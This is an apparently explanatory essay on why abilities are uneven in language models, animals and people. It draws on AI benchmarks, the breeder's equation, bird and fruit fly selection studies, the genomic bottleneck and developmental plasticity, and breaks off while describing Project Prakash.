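# How evolution, development and training data produce uneven abilities in people, animals and AI systems

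## Ability profiles and how to compare them across minds

An ability profile is the pattern of scores that one person, one species or one AI model gets across many tasks. Profiles are rarely even. Somebody who reads quickly may get lost in a car park, and a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) may write good software and misread a clock. Psychologists, biologists and AI researchers have all studied this unevenness, mostly in separate literatures. They attribute it to natural selection, brain growth and practice in animals and people, and to the data and goals that developers choose for training in AI models. AI researchers usually call it "jaggedness".

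Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's strongest model of late 2026, shows how wide the spread in abilities can get. In 1957 the Swiss mathematician Hugo Hadwiger conjectured that eight smaller copies of a convex solid (one without dents, holes or cavities) are always enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, since a smaller copy can cover at most one of its corners. Mathematicians had proved that 16 copies are enough for any convex solid in 1999, and lowered the number to 14 in 2023. Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić (2026) settled the three-dimensional case in *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions*. An experimental harness (software that organizes a model's attempts at a task) running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof with what they call "minimal human steering". Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026) explains the idea in terms of lighting.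 Two distant lamps on opposite sides light everything except a thin band around the middle of the solid, and six more lamps light the band. A second harness wrote the proof out for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs step by step, and the proof passed.

That same week, Google DeepMind released a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One of them shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups the questions into families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the families and that the best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, the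 model behind the Hadwiger proof, therefore got at least one elementary answer wrong in roughly one family in five.

The contrast is real, but the test conditions differed. The proof came from a harness that could organize many attempts, while the exam allowed no tools and no chance to reconsider between questions. The exam also wasn't a random sample of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it. People make mistakes too. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. A rater who had a 0.908 probability of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time.

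A model with 97% accuracy would pass about 61% of families (0.97 to the sixteenth power) if it made its mistakes at random. The top five models passed 85.8% on average, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers in the study. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the two largest groups as misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

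The word "jagged" entered this discussion in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied management consultants working with GPT-4. The model helped the consultants on many tasks but misled them on another that looked no harder, and the paper drew the limit of the model's abilities as an irregular line. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" the next year. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes his post, in which he says that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, both "by human standards". Karpathy has since attributed the difference between human and machine profiles to different selection pressures. The phrase "by human standards" matters at least as much as that explanation, because it specifies what the machine's abilities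 are measured against.

### Uneven by which yardstick

A yardstick is the reference group or scale used to judge whether a score is high or low. Research on people, other animals and AI uses different yardsticks, so "uneven" means something different in each field.

A psychologist who calls a child strong in vocabulary and weak in spatial reasoning is comparing the child with other children. The usual method is to take the child's score on each test, subtract the reference group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely its scores spread). The average child therefore scores zero on every test, however hard the test is. Almost nobody can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, for example, so being unable to do it doesn't appear as a weakness in anyone's profile.

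Biologists compare species with each other. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Balda and Kamil of two related birds. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, did better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, which rely far less on stored seeds. This comparison between nutcrackers and jays doesn't depend on how hard a human would find the tasks.

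People usually judge an AI model's performance on a task by how hard humans find it, so they are more surprised when a model fails to count mugs than when it fails to prove a theorem. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports two results from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The best models scored 93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 81.2% for human experts. On a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model scored 50.1%, against 90.1% for people. Later models may have beaten both scores, but the human baselines would still differ, because the science test compares models with experts and reading a clock takes no expertise. Measured against an average adult, the models' lead in science would be much larger.

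People who make the common remark that humans are well-rounded and AI is jagged are using two different standards. They judge a person against other people, which hides whatever all people do badly, but they judge a model by how hard humans find each task, which makes the tasks all people do badly appear as the model's peaks.

The following table uses invented scores, in per cent correct, to compare an imaginary model first with the average adult and then with the average of other models.

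| Task (invented figures) | This model | Average adult | Difference | Other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading analogue clocks | 70 | 95 | −25 | 45 | +25 |
| Graduate chemistry questions | 85 | 30 | +55 | 90 | −5 |
| Summarizing a news story | 90 | 85 | +5 | 90 | 0 |
| Multiplying six-digit numbers without aids | 60 | 5 | +55 | 80 | −20 |

Compared with adults, the model has its one gap in clock reading, and multiplication is one of its two peaks. Compared with other models, multiplication is the gap and clock reading is a peak. The range from lowest to highest also changes, from 80 points against adults to 45 against other models, though the raw scores span only 30 points. The choice of unit matters too. Suppose the standard deviation among adults is 5 points for clock reading and 25 for chemistry. The model is then five standard deviations below adults in clock reading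 and just over two above them in chemistry, so the gap now looks larger than the peak.

Models can also be compared with people by how closely their answers match, whether or not those answers are correct. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 50 language models 258 experiments from cognitive science, including questions with no right answer, such as who deserves blame for an accident with several causes. They scored the models using R², which is 1 when a model's average responses track the human averages perfectly. A model could in principle score well while reproducing human mistakes, or poorly despite answering every factual question correctly. The best model reached 0.59 on experiments in text, where two halves of the human data agree at 0.93. Models have improved on this measure much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and coding.

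### Is human intelligence general?

If human abilities are themselves uneven, then "jagged by human standards" describes a mismatch between two specialized systems. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist and that people are highly specialized. He thinks people seem general to themselves because they never notice the problems they cannot conceive of.

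As part of his argument, he counts the conceivable visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible patterns, and $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways of sorting those patterns into "yes" and "no". Each way of sorting them is a visual task, and a brain with some hundred trillion connections, each storing a few bits, can perform only a minuscule fraction of these tasks.

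Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns, but argued that the brain's architecture is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His example was chess, which people invented and learned to play superbly with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun replied that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that being able to compute something in principle is of little use if the computation is hopelessly inefficient.

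LeCun and Hassabis are averaging over different sets of tasks. LeCun's set contains every possible function, and no brain or machine is general over that set. Hassabis means the tasks a learner could pick up with enough time and support, a standard that is much easier to meet and closer to the everyday meaning of "general". The counting argument is correct, but it proves little about the tasks people care about, since almost all the functions it counts are patternless. LeCun's more modest point still holds. The tasks people call easy are the ones human brains happen to do with little effort, so a list of them is not a neutral scale of difficulty.

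### How a language model gets its abilities

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. This is one reason models have had trouble counting the letters in a word. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A separate program then compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, to make that token a little more probable. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *The Yale Review*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", where the model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

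The procedure doesn't require English text. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, applied it to the sliding puzzle in which a player puts fifteen numbered tiles in order. He wrote each solved game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols, with the starting position followed by the moves, and trained a model to continue such sentences. The model therefore chooses each move by predicting the next symbol.

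Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers then train it on conversations and instructions, and human workers compare its answers so that further training can favour the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. This method suits mathematics and programming. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* notes, in its account of Karpathy's views, that the method suits writing or consulting much less well because nobody has a clean check for those.

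### Anderson's three questions

Birds, people and language models come about in such different ways that comparing them requires some common terms. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed three for analyzing human thinking: the goal a system was shaped for, the environment it was shaped in, and the limits on its computing. McCoy and colleagues later applied these terms to machines. For a pretrained language model, they identify the goal as next-word prediction, the environment as internet text, and the limits as those of the transformer, a type of neural network.

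Each question concerns one way that abilities can fail to match present demands, and McCoy and colleagues illustrate all three with examples from the human body. The mammalian skeleton evolved for walking on four legs, but the goal changed to walking on two, and people get back pain as a result. A taste for fatty food was useful where fat was scarce, but the environment changed, and the same taste does harm where doughnuts are easy to buy. The blind spot in each eye has a different kind of cause, which is that the optic nerve has to leave the retina somewhere, and there are no light-sensitive cells at that point.

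Talk of goals is shorthand, since natural selection has no intentions and many traits, such as the blind spot, are by-products that serve no purpose. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this type can mislead. They also left the later stages of training out of their analysis, conjecturing that pretraining does more to shape a model's basic nature because it is much longer. That was a reasonable starting point in 2023, but it is less safe now that developers put so much effort into reinforcement learning. For a current model, the first question has at least two answers, text prediction and whatever training targets its developers chose afterwards.

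### When an analogy carries over

An analogical inference is a conclusion about one system drawn from its likeness to another. Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge such an inference, since any two things are alike in endless ways. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the likenesses between two cases from the causal relations within each case, and argued that the inference depends on the causal relations. Paul Bartha developed the idea in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He requires an explicit connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. He also requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it.

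Nutcrackers store thousands of seeds and have a strong spatial memory. Their seeds lie scattered in the ground with nothing to mark them, so a bird that forgets the places goes hungry, and selection favours the birds that remember. Acorn woodpeckers also store thousands of acorns, but in holes that they drill in a few storage trees, so they only have to find the tree to find their food. The analogy with nutcrackers therefore gives no grounds for inferring that acorn woodpeckers have a strong spatial memory, though they may have one for some other reason. The inference would be a good one for a different bird that buries its seeds in scattered places and lives on them through the winter, even if that bird looked nothing like a nutcracker.

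The same test applies when we give language models exams made for people. A high mark in the bar exam is decent evidence that a human candidate can handle legal problems, because a person can memorize only so much and must work out many of the answers. The Yale Review points out that such tests were designed for candidates who haven't memorized large parts of the internet. A model may reach the right answer in a way that no human candidate could, and then its mark no longer indicates the ability the exam is meant to measure. This happened with GPT-4, now an old model, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on those published later.

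## How natural selection builds some abilities and not others

Clark's nutcrackers probably have good memories for places because, over many generations, birds with worse memories starved. This kind of explanation makes three claims, which Cauchoix and Chaine (2016) set out for cognition in general in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*: individual birds differ in how well they remember, part of that difference is genetically inherited, and birds with better memories survive longer or raise more young in the conditions they live in. If all three are true, the population's average memory improves over the generations, but if any is false, selection on memory can't improve it, however useful a better memory would be.

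Individual differences are usually easy to find, but finding out how much of the variation is genetic is much harder. Cauchoix and Chaine cite an analysis of three common tests in which animals of the same species ranged almost continuously from 25% to 100% correct. Age, sex and past experience account for some of that spread, and offspring don't inherit their parents' experience.

### The breeder's equation

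Plant and animal breeders use a short formula to predict how far a trait will move in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$, the selection differential, is the average score of the animals that become parents minus the average of their whole generation. $R$, the response, is the offspring's average minus that starting average. The heritability, $h^2$, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the trait's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up.

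Suppose memory has a heritability of 0.2 in a population of birds, and the birds that breed score 0.3 standard deviations above average. The next generation will score 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations higher than the last. The other 0.24 of the parents' advantage came from things like good food in the nest, which their young don't inherit. At this rate the average would rise by a full standard deviation in about 17 generations, which is very fast by evolutionary standards. The rate seldom holds for long, because conditions change and selection can use up genetic variation. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) adds that the formula relies on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve, which nobody can observe directly.

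Abilities also don't evolve one at a time, since many genes affect several traits. The version of the equation for several traits is

$$\Delta z = G\beta$$

Here $\Delta z$ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. $\beta$ lists the selection gradients, which measure how steeply reproductive success rises with each trait when the others stay the same. $G$ is a table with each trait's genetic variance along its diagonal. The other entries are genetic covariances between pairs of traits, which are positive where the genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other and negative where they tend to lower it.

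Take two abilities, memory for places and memory for colours, measured in standard deviations. Each has a genetic variance of 0.2, the covariance between them is 0.1, and only memory for places affects reproduction:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta z_{\text{places}}\\ \Delta z_{\text{colours}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.06\\ 0.03\end{pmatrix}$$

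Memory for colours improves by 0.03 even though it does not affect any bird's success. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses the same arithmetic to separate a plant trait's direct response to selection from the indirect response caused by its genetic correlations with other traits.

An indirect response can also cancel a direct one. Suppose the second trait is resistance to infection, which has a covariance of −0.1 with memory for places and matters twice as much for reproduction, with a gradient of 0.6 rather than 0.3. The change in memory is then 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0. Average memory stays the same even though every bird would benefit from a better memory and the birds differ genetically in memory.

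### Memory for hidden seeds

Most early tests of whether selection favours better cognition compared species, often using brain size as a stand-in for ability. These comparisons are hard to interpret. Species with large brains also spend more energy on them and take longer to mature, so a link between brain size and long life may have little to do with intelligence. Researchers also have to infer the conditions a species evolved in from the conditions it lives in now. These problems are not limited to studies of brain size. Nutcrackers and scrub jays have been compared using memory tests, but the two species differ in many ways besides how many seeds they store.

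Comparing individuals within one population avoids most of these problems. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, testing 227 wild mountain chickadees in the Sierra Nevada over six years and tracking them for nine. Mountain chickadees weigh about 12 grams and don't migrate, even though some winters bring as much as 17 feet of snow. According to University of Nevada, Reno's *Chickadees with better spatial memory live longer*, the birds hide their seeds one at a time across their home ranges, so a thief who finds one hiding place gets only one seed. But this leaves each chickadee with thousands of hiding places to find again.

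Each bird wore a leg tag that a feeder could read. The researchers hung feeders in groups of eight, set only one to open for a given bird, and counted how many wrong feeders the bird visited before it reached the right one. A bird that tried the feeders in random order would make 3.5 errors on average, and every bird did better than that over its first 20 trials. After four days, the researchers assigned each bird to a new feeder to test reversal learning, which requires the bird to stop going back to the old one. Every trial in both tests ended with a seed, so the experiment didn't leave poor learners hungry.

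The chickadees lived 2.1 years on average, and the oldest reached eight. Birds that made fewer errors on the first test lived longer, and the link remained when Welklin and colleagues left out the birds that died in their first winter. The fitted model predicts a lifespan of 3.1 years for the best learners and 1.2 years for the worst. Chickadees breed once a year and lay about seven eggs, so two extra years could mean 14 more offspring. Performance on the reversal test had no detectable link with lifespan.

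The study compared birds whose memories differed naturally, so something other than memory could in principle explain the result. For instance, a sickly bird might learn slowly and die young. The reversal test partly checks for this, because a sickly bird should do badly on it too. Welklin and colleagues would have liked to test something else as well, such as how well the birds learn to tell colours apart, but couldn't do so in the field.

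Reversal learning, a standard measure of flexibility, made no detectable difference to these chickadees' survival, even though their winters are unpredictable. Under the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a popular explanation of why intelligence evolves, flexible animals should survive better because they can cope with unpredictable conditions. Welklin and colleagues suggest that chickadees instead rely on stored food to make winter more predictable. If so, selection has improved the specific ability to find that food.

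Whether that ability is heritable seems to depend on the species. A genetic study of 42 mountain chickadees found about ten places in the genome that together accounted for 87% of the variation in spatial performance. With so few birds, that figure is probably too high, but it suggests a substantial genetic component. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025), in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, found almost no heritability in the toutouwai, or North Island robin, of New Zealand. They gave 40 wild robins a board with eight covered wells, one of which always held a mealworm, and counted how many lids each bird flipped in 30 trials. The best possible score was 30 and the worst was 240, and the robins scored between 72 and 133. The researchers then used family trees to check whether relatives had similar scores.

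The estimated heritability of spatial memory was 0.037, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.139. With that heritability and the same selection differential of 0.3, the breeder's equation gives a change of about 0.011 standard deviations per generation, so a change of one standard deviation would take about 90 generations instead of 17. The estimated heritability of the distance that robins carried food before hiding it was 0.227, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.562.

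Vámos and colleagues offer several explanations. The sample was small, and they didn't know the parents of 31 of the 71 birds. Selection may also be weaker in robins, which usually recover their food within hours or days and can find large insects even in midwinter. Experience may matter more than genes if birds that lose food to thieves start hiding it in more places and improve their memories with the practice. Strong selection in the past may also have used up the useful genetic variation. Low heritability would then be a result of selection, not evidence against it. Similarly, the number of fingers on a human hand has low heritability because most of the differences between people come from accidents, even though genes build the hand.

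### What better learning costs

A useful, heritable ability can still fail to spread, because nerve tissue uses a lot of energy. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* notes that the human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Selection experiments are a good way to find out what an animal gives up for better learning, because the experimenter decides which animals breed and can then look for anything else that has changed.

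Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for learning. They gave the flies two surfaces to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice, and added quinine to one of them. Quinine tastes bitter, but flies can't smell it. Three hours later they offered fresh orange and pineapple surfaces without quinine. A fly that remembered would still avoid the fruit that had been bitter, and they bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the other fruit. They alternated the bitter fruit between generations, so an inherited liking for orange would not have helped.

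The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations had evolved a robust response, while unselected populations still showed none. With enough training, the unselected flies reached similar scores, but they learned more slowly and lost most of their preference within an hour. The selected flies had also become better at avoiding a smell that signalled violent shaking, although nobody had bred them for that. The equation $\Delta z = G\beta$ predicts this when the two abilities have a positive genetic covariance.

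In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) found that as flies evolved better learning, their larvae consistently became worse competitors. Selection for other traits can also reduce learning. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) report in *Learning ability and longevity* that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young, and *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) describes a similar loss in flies that had adapted to poor food. These trade-offs may explain why wild flies haven't evolved the learning ability that laboratory breeding can produce so quickly.

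The drawback of faster learning isn't always so clear. In *What are the costs of learning?*, a study of parasitic wasps bred for fast learning, the selected wasps lived as long and laid as many eggs as the others. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning gradually declined once selection stopped. But the wasps lived in comfortable laboratory conditions, and a small drawback may matter only to an animal that is short of food.

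In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) selected for brain size rather than performance on a task. They couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, so they let each pair breed before killing and dissecting the parents. They then bred from the offspring of parents with unusually large or small brains for their body length. After only two generations, the two groups differed by about 9% in relative brain size. The large-brained females did better on a test of numerical learning, while the males showed no benefit. But larger brains came with smaller guts (20% smaller in males and 8% in females) and 19% fewer offspring, according to Scientific American.

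How much a larger brain improves learning is still disputed. In a later maze experiment, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that large-brained males learned the way to a female faster. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested female guppies on repeated reversals and found that brain size made no difference to how they learned. The brains of the two groups differed by 15.4% by the fifth generation, so the result wasn't due to too small a difference in brain size. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) showed in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* that selection for brain size also altered the fishes' temperament. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello warned against extending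 the trade-off between brain and gut beyond guppies, since other species may meet the demands of a larger brain in other ways.

### Fitting a brain into a genome

Selection can act only on what parents pass on, which is a genome rather than a finished brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how much wiring a genome could describe. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ connections each. Identifying one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, since $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$, so a complete list of the $10^{14}$ connections would need $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits.

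By Zador's figures, specifying every connection in a human brain would take roughly 600,000 times the information the genome can hold, even if every letter of it described wiring. (Zador himself puts the gap slightly higher, at six orders of magnitude or more.) He calls this limit on inherited wiring the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't apply to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome has ample room to specify them all. A mammal's genome instead has to contain rules for building the brain as it grows. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

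Some of these rules produce an evolved prior, a built-in bias or structure that makes certain things easy to learn or do. In one of Zador's examples, different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. More often the inherited part is a framework that experience fills in. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, using cells that become active in particular places, but each rat has to learn which places its cells represent.

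Zador explains the balance between inborn and learned behaviour with two imaginary species that end up equally capable. Species X has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while species Y has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. Species X outcompetes Y because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. Relying more on learning is an advantage only if it leads to greater adult ability, as it can where conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal, for example, might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are. Zador concludes that selection favours animals that restrict their learning to what they need to survive.

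Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used an artificial network that recognizes handwritten digits and has 636,010 adjustable numbers, mostly connection weights. Each neuron had a label, a short string of ones and zeros. A much smaller set of networks represented the genome and used the labels of two neurons to calculate how strongly they should be connected. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small ones to reproduce its weights as closely as they could, used them to rebuild the large network, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

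A network built from a "genome" of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller than the network itself, recognized 94% of the digits with no further training. A fully trained network without compression recognized 98%, and guessing would give 10%. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network, accuracy was 79%. Shuffling the weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the ability depended on how the connections were arranged and not just on their typical strengths.

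Shuvaev and colleagues also expected compression to keep the most general features and so help the network with related tasks, but the results were mixed. A genome that had evolved for digits made a network slightly slower at learning to recognize clothes, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits. Another, which had evolved for photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, helped a network learn house numbers just as well as copying all the weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. In the test with photographs, compression gave the network a better start but didn't make it learn any faster after that. More recently, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a similar method to wire together the modules of a network for short-term memory tasks. With large modules, the method needed far fewer trained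 parameters than direct training, and with small ones, the finished networks were less affected by random disturbance.

These simulations show that a short description can contain a good deal of skill, but they don't simulate evolution. The small networks copied what the large one had just learned, whereas animals can't write what they learn into their genes. The compression in the digit experiments was also several hundred times weaker than a human genome would need. A genome has far less room than a brain, but which abilities it contains also depends on which failures leave animals with fewer surviving offspring.

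### Does failing at a task mean death?

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy argues that language models have more uneven abilities than animals because failure has less severe consequences for models. Animals face many tasks at once, among rivals and predators, and "failing at any task means death". He thinks this gives them much more general intelligence. A language model doesn't die if it fails to count the r's in "strawberry", so no comparable pressure evens out its abilities.

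Shuvaev and colleagues use a formula that helps to test this. If $p(t)$ is the chance that an animal is still alive at time $t$, and $c(t)$ is the share of attempts at a task that it gets right, then

$$p(t+1) = p(t)\,[1 - \alpha(1 - c(t))]$$

$\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how deadly a failure is. Karpathy's phrase, taken literally, means that $\alpha$ is 1 for every task. Suppose it is 0.1, and compare newborns of Zador's two species before either has learned anything. After ten steps, 98% of species X would be alive, but only 60% of species Y. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the figures are 99.98% and 99.5%, and even a modest disadvantage from building the better brain could outweigh the benefit.

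Karpathy's argument is a good one for tasks where $\alpha$ is large. An animal has to both find food and avoid predators, and great skill at one doesn't make up for failure at the other. If it has a 0.5 chance of surviving hunger and a 0.9 chance of surviving predators, and the two risks are independent, its overall chance is 0.45. Adding 0.1 to its chance of surviving hunger raises the overall chance to 0.54, while adding 0.1 to its chance of surviving predators raises it only to 0.50. Improving the weakest vital ability therefore brings the largest gain. A developer who judges a model by its average score has no such reason to start with the weakest ability, because gaining ten points on any test raises the average by the same amount.

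For most other tasks $\alpha$ is close to zero, and animals' abilities are correspondingly uneven. Chickadees that were slow to give up an old feeder lived about as long as the rest. Wild fruit flies survive with a memory for bitter fruit so poor that Mery and Kawecki's test couldn't detect it. Death is also an imperfect measure. A bird that never attracts a mate may live for years and leave no descendants, and a failure that kills an animal after it has raised its last young doesn't reduce its number of offspring.

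Selection also can't prepare animals for tasks that their ancestors never faced. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. Where there are brightly lit hotels behind the beach, they crawl inland instead. Many die, but electric light is too recent for selection to have removed the error.

However, some abilities that were never selected for are strengths. Kawecki points out that riding a bicycle and solving differential equations can't have helped Pleistocene hunter-gatherers to reproduce, so these skills must be by-products of selection for something else. Breeding his flies to remember bitter fruit also made them better at learning about shaking, which shows on a small scale how this can happen. This supports a weaker version of Karpathy's claim, that selection for learning in a varied and dangerous world produces an ability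 to learn that extends to new tasks.

Only this weaker version explains his own example. Natural selection didn't favor ancestors who could count the r's in a word, because writing is only about five thousand years old and until recently most people couldn't read. People can count the letters in "strawberry" because they inherited brains that can learn to read and count, and were taught to do both.

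## How brain development and practice shape a person's abilities

A newborn's brain is already partly organized, but much of its fine wiring forms after birth. The genomic bottleneck simulations showed that short wiring rules can build a network that works without further training. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) found the same with a different model in *Complex computation from developmental priors*. But inherited rules can't specify the layout of a child's home or the words of the local language, and in mammals they leave even basic parts of vision unfinished.

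Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, distinguished two ways in which experience completes the brain's wiring. Experience-expectant plasticity relies on input that every normal environment supplies, such as edges between light and dark. Nerve cells form more connections, or synapses, than the brain will keep, and activity from the senses determines which ones survive. Experience-dependent plasticity stores what a particular individual encounters, such as a source of food or a new word. It seems to work mainly by forming new synapses in response to those encounters. The review *From Sensation to Action* adds experience-independent plasticity, in which genes and spontaneous nerve activity guide growth without outside input.

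Brain development is "expectant" only in a metaphorical sense. Every generation saw light and edges, so genes that only outlined the brain's wiring did no harm, and sensory input could make perception more precise than a rough genetic outline would. The drawback is that the rare animal that misses this input suffers lasting damage.

### How missing input changes the brain

The process is simplest in the connections between nerves and muscles. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. Over the next two weeks, all but one of each fibre's connections disappear, leaving an orderly pattern.

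Something similar happens in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight. In young monkeys, nerve fibres carrying signals from the two eyes overlap there and later draw back into alternating bands about 0.4 millimetres wide. If researchers keep one eye closed early in life, its bands end up narrow and the other eye's wide, and the monkey sees very poorly with that eye once it is opened. Closing both eyes does much less damage, so a lack of light can't be the whole cause. Greenough and colleagues conclude that fibres from the two eyes compete for space.

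A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which input has unusually large and lasting effects. Closing one of a kitten's eyes does the most damage in the first two months of life and almost none if it begins after three or four months. But kittens kept in the dark for as long as ten months were still highly sensitive, so normal sight seems to help end the period. The early burst of new synapses depends less on light. In macaque monkeys, it starts two months before birth and lasts until about two months after. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* reports that synapses form at the same rate in monkeys born early, even though they see light sooner.

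The evidence for a similar process in babies' movements is weaker. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes two studies by Bell and Fox, who recorded electrical activity from babies' scalps. Activity in different parts of the brain was more closely coordinated in babies who had been crawling for one to four weeks than in babies who couldn't crawl yet or had crawled for nine weeks or more. Bell and Fox interpreted this as a surplus of synapses followed by pruning. However, synapses can't be counted from scalp recordings, and the studies compared different babies instead of following the same babies as they learned to crawl.

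The best-known experiments on experience-dependent plasticity compared rats living alone in bare cages with rats living in groups of about a dozen, among toys that the researchers changed every day. The rats with toys had 20% to 25% more synapses per neuron in part of the visual cortex, a difference of about 2,000 per neuron, and were generally better at learning complex mazes. Rats kept in small cages inside the larger one, where they could see the toys but not explore them, did little better in mazes than rats without any toys. Greenough and colleagues avoid calling the large cages "enriched" because they are enriched only in comparison with ordinary laboratory conditions. The differences between the groups may therefore partly reflect deprivation in the bare cages.

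Exercise or stress could also change the brain, so another experiment limited what each half of the brain could learn. In rats, most fibres from each eye cross to the opposite side. The researchers surgically separated the two halves and covered one eye with an opaque contact lens during maze training. Neurons in the half opposite the uncovered eye grew more branches than those in the other half, whereas stress hormones would have reached both. The rats in this work were adults, so this kind of plasticity continues after childhood.

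### Children who gained their sight late

Researchers could not ethically blindfold children for years, but some children grow up blind because no doctor has treated them. Project Prakash, founded by the MIT professor Pawan Sinha, finds such children in India, treats them and studies how their sight develops. By the time Sinha, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013) published *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*, the project had screened more than 40,000 children and operated on more than 400. Many had been born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye.

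Kalia, Lesmes and colleagues tested 11 patients who had surgery between the ages of 8 and 17 (*Development of pattern vision following early and extended blindness*, 2014). They measured contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark, which normally stops improving at about age 7. Over six months, five of the 11 improved, and two of those could then see patterns about 30 times fainter than at their first test. One of the two had at first needed a contrast of 50% to see a pattern and now needed less than 1%.

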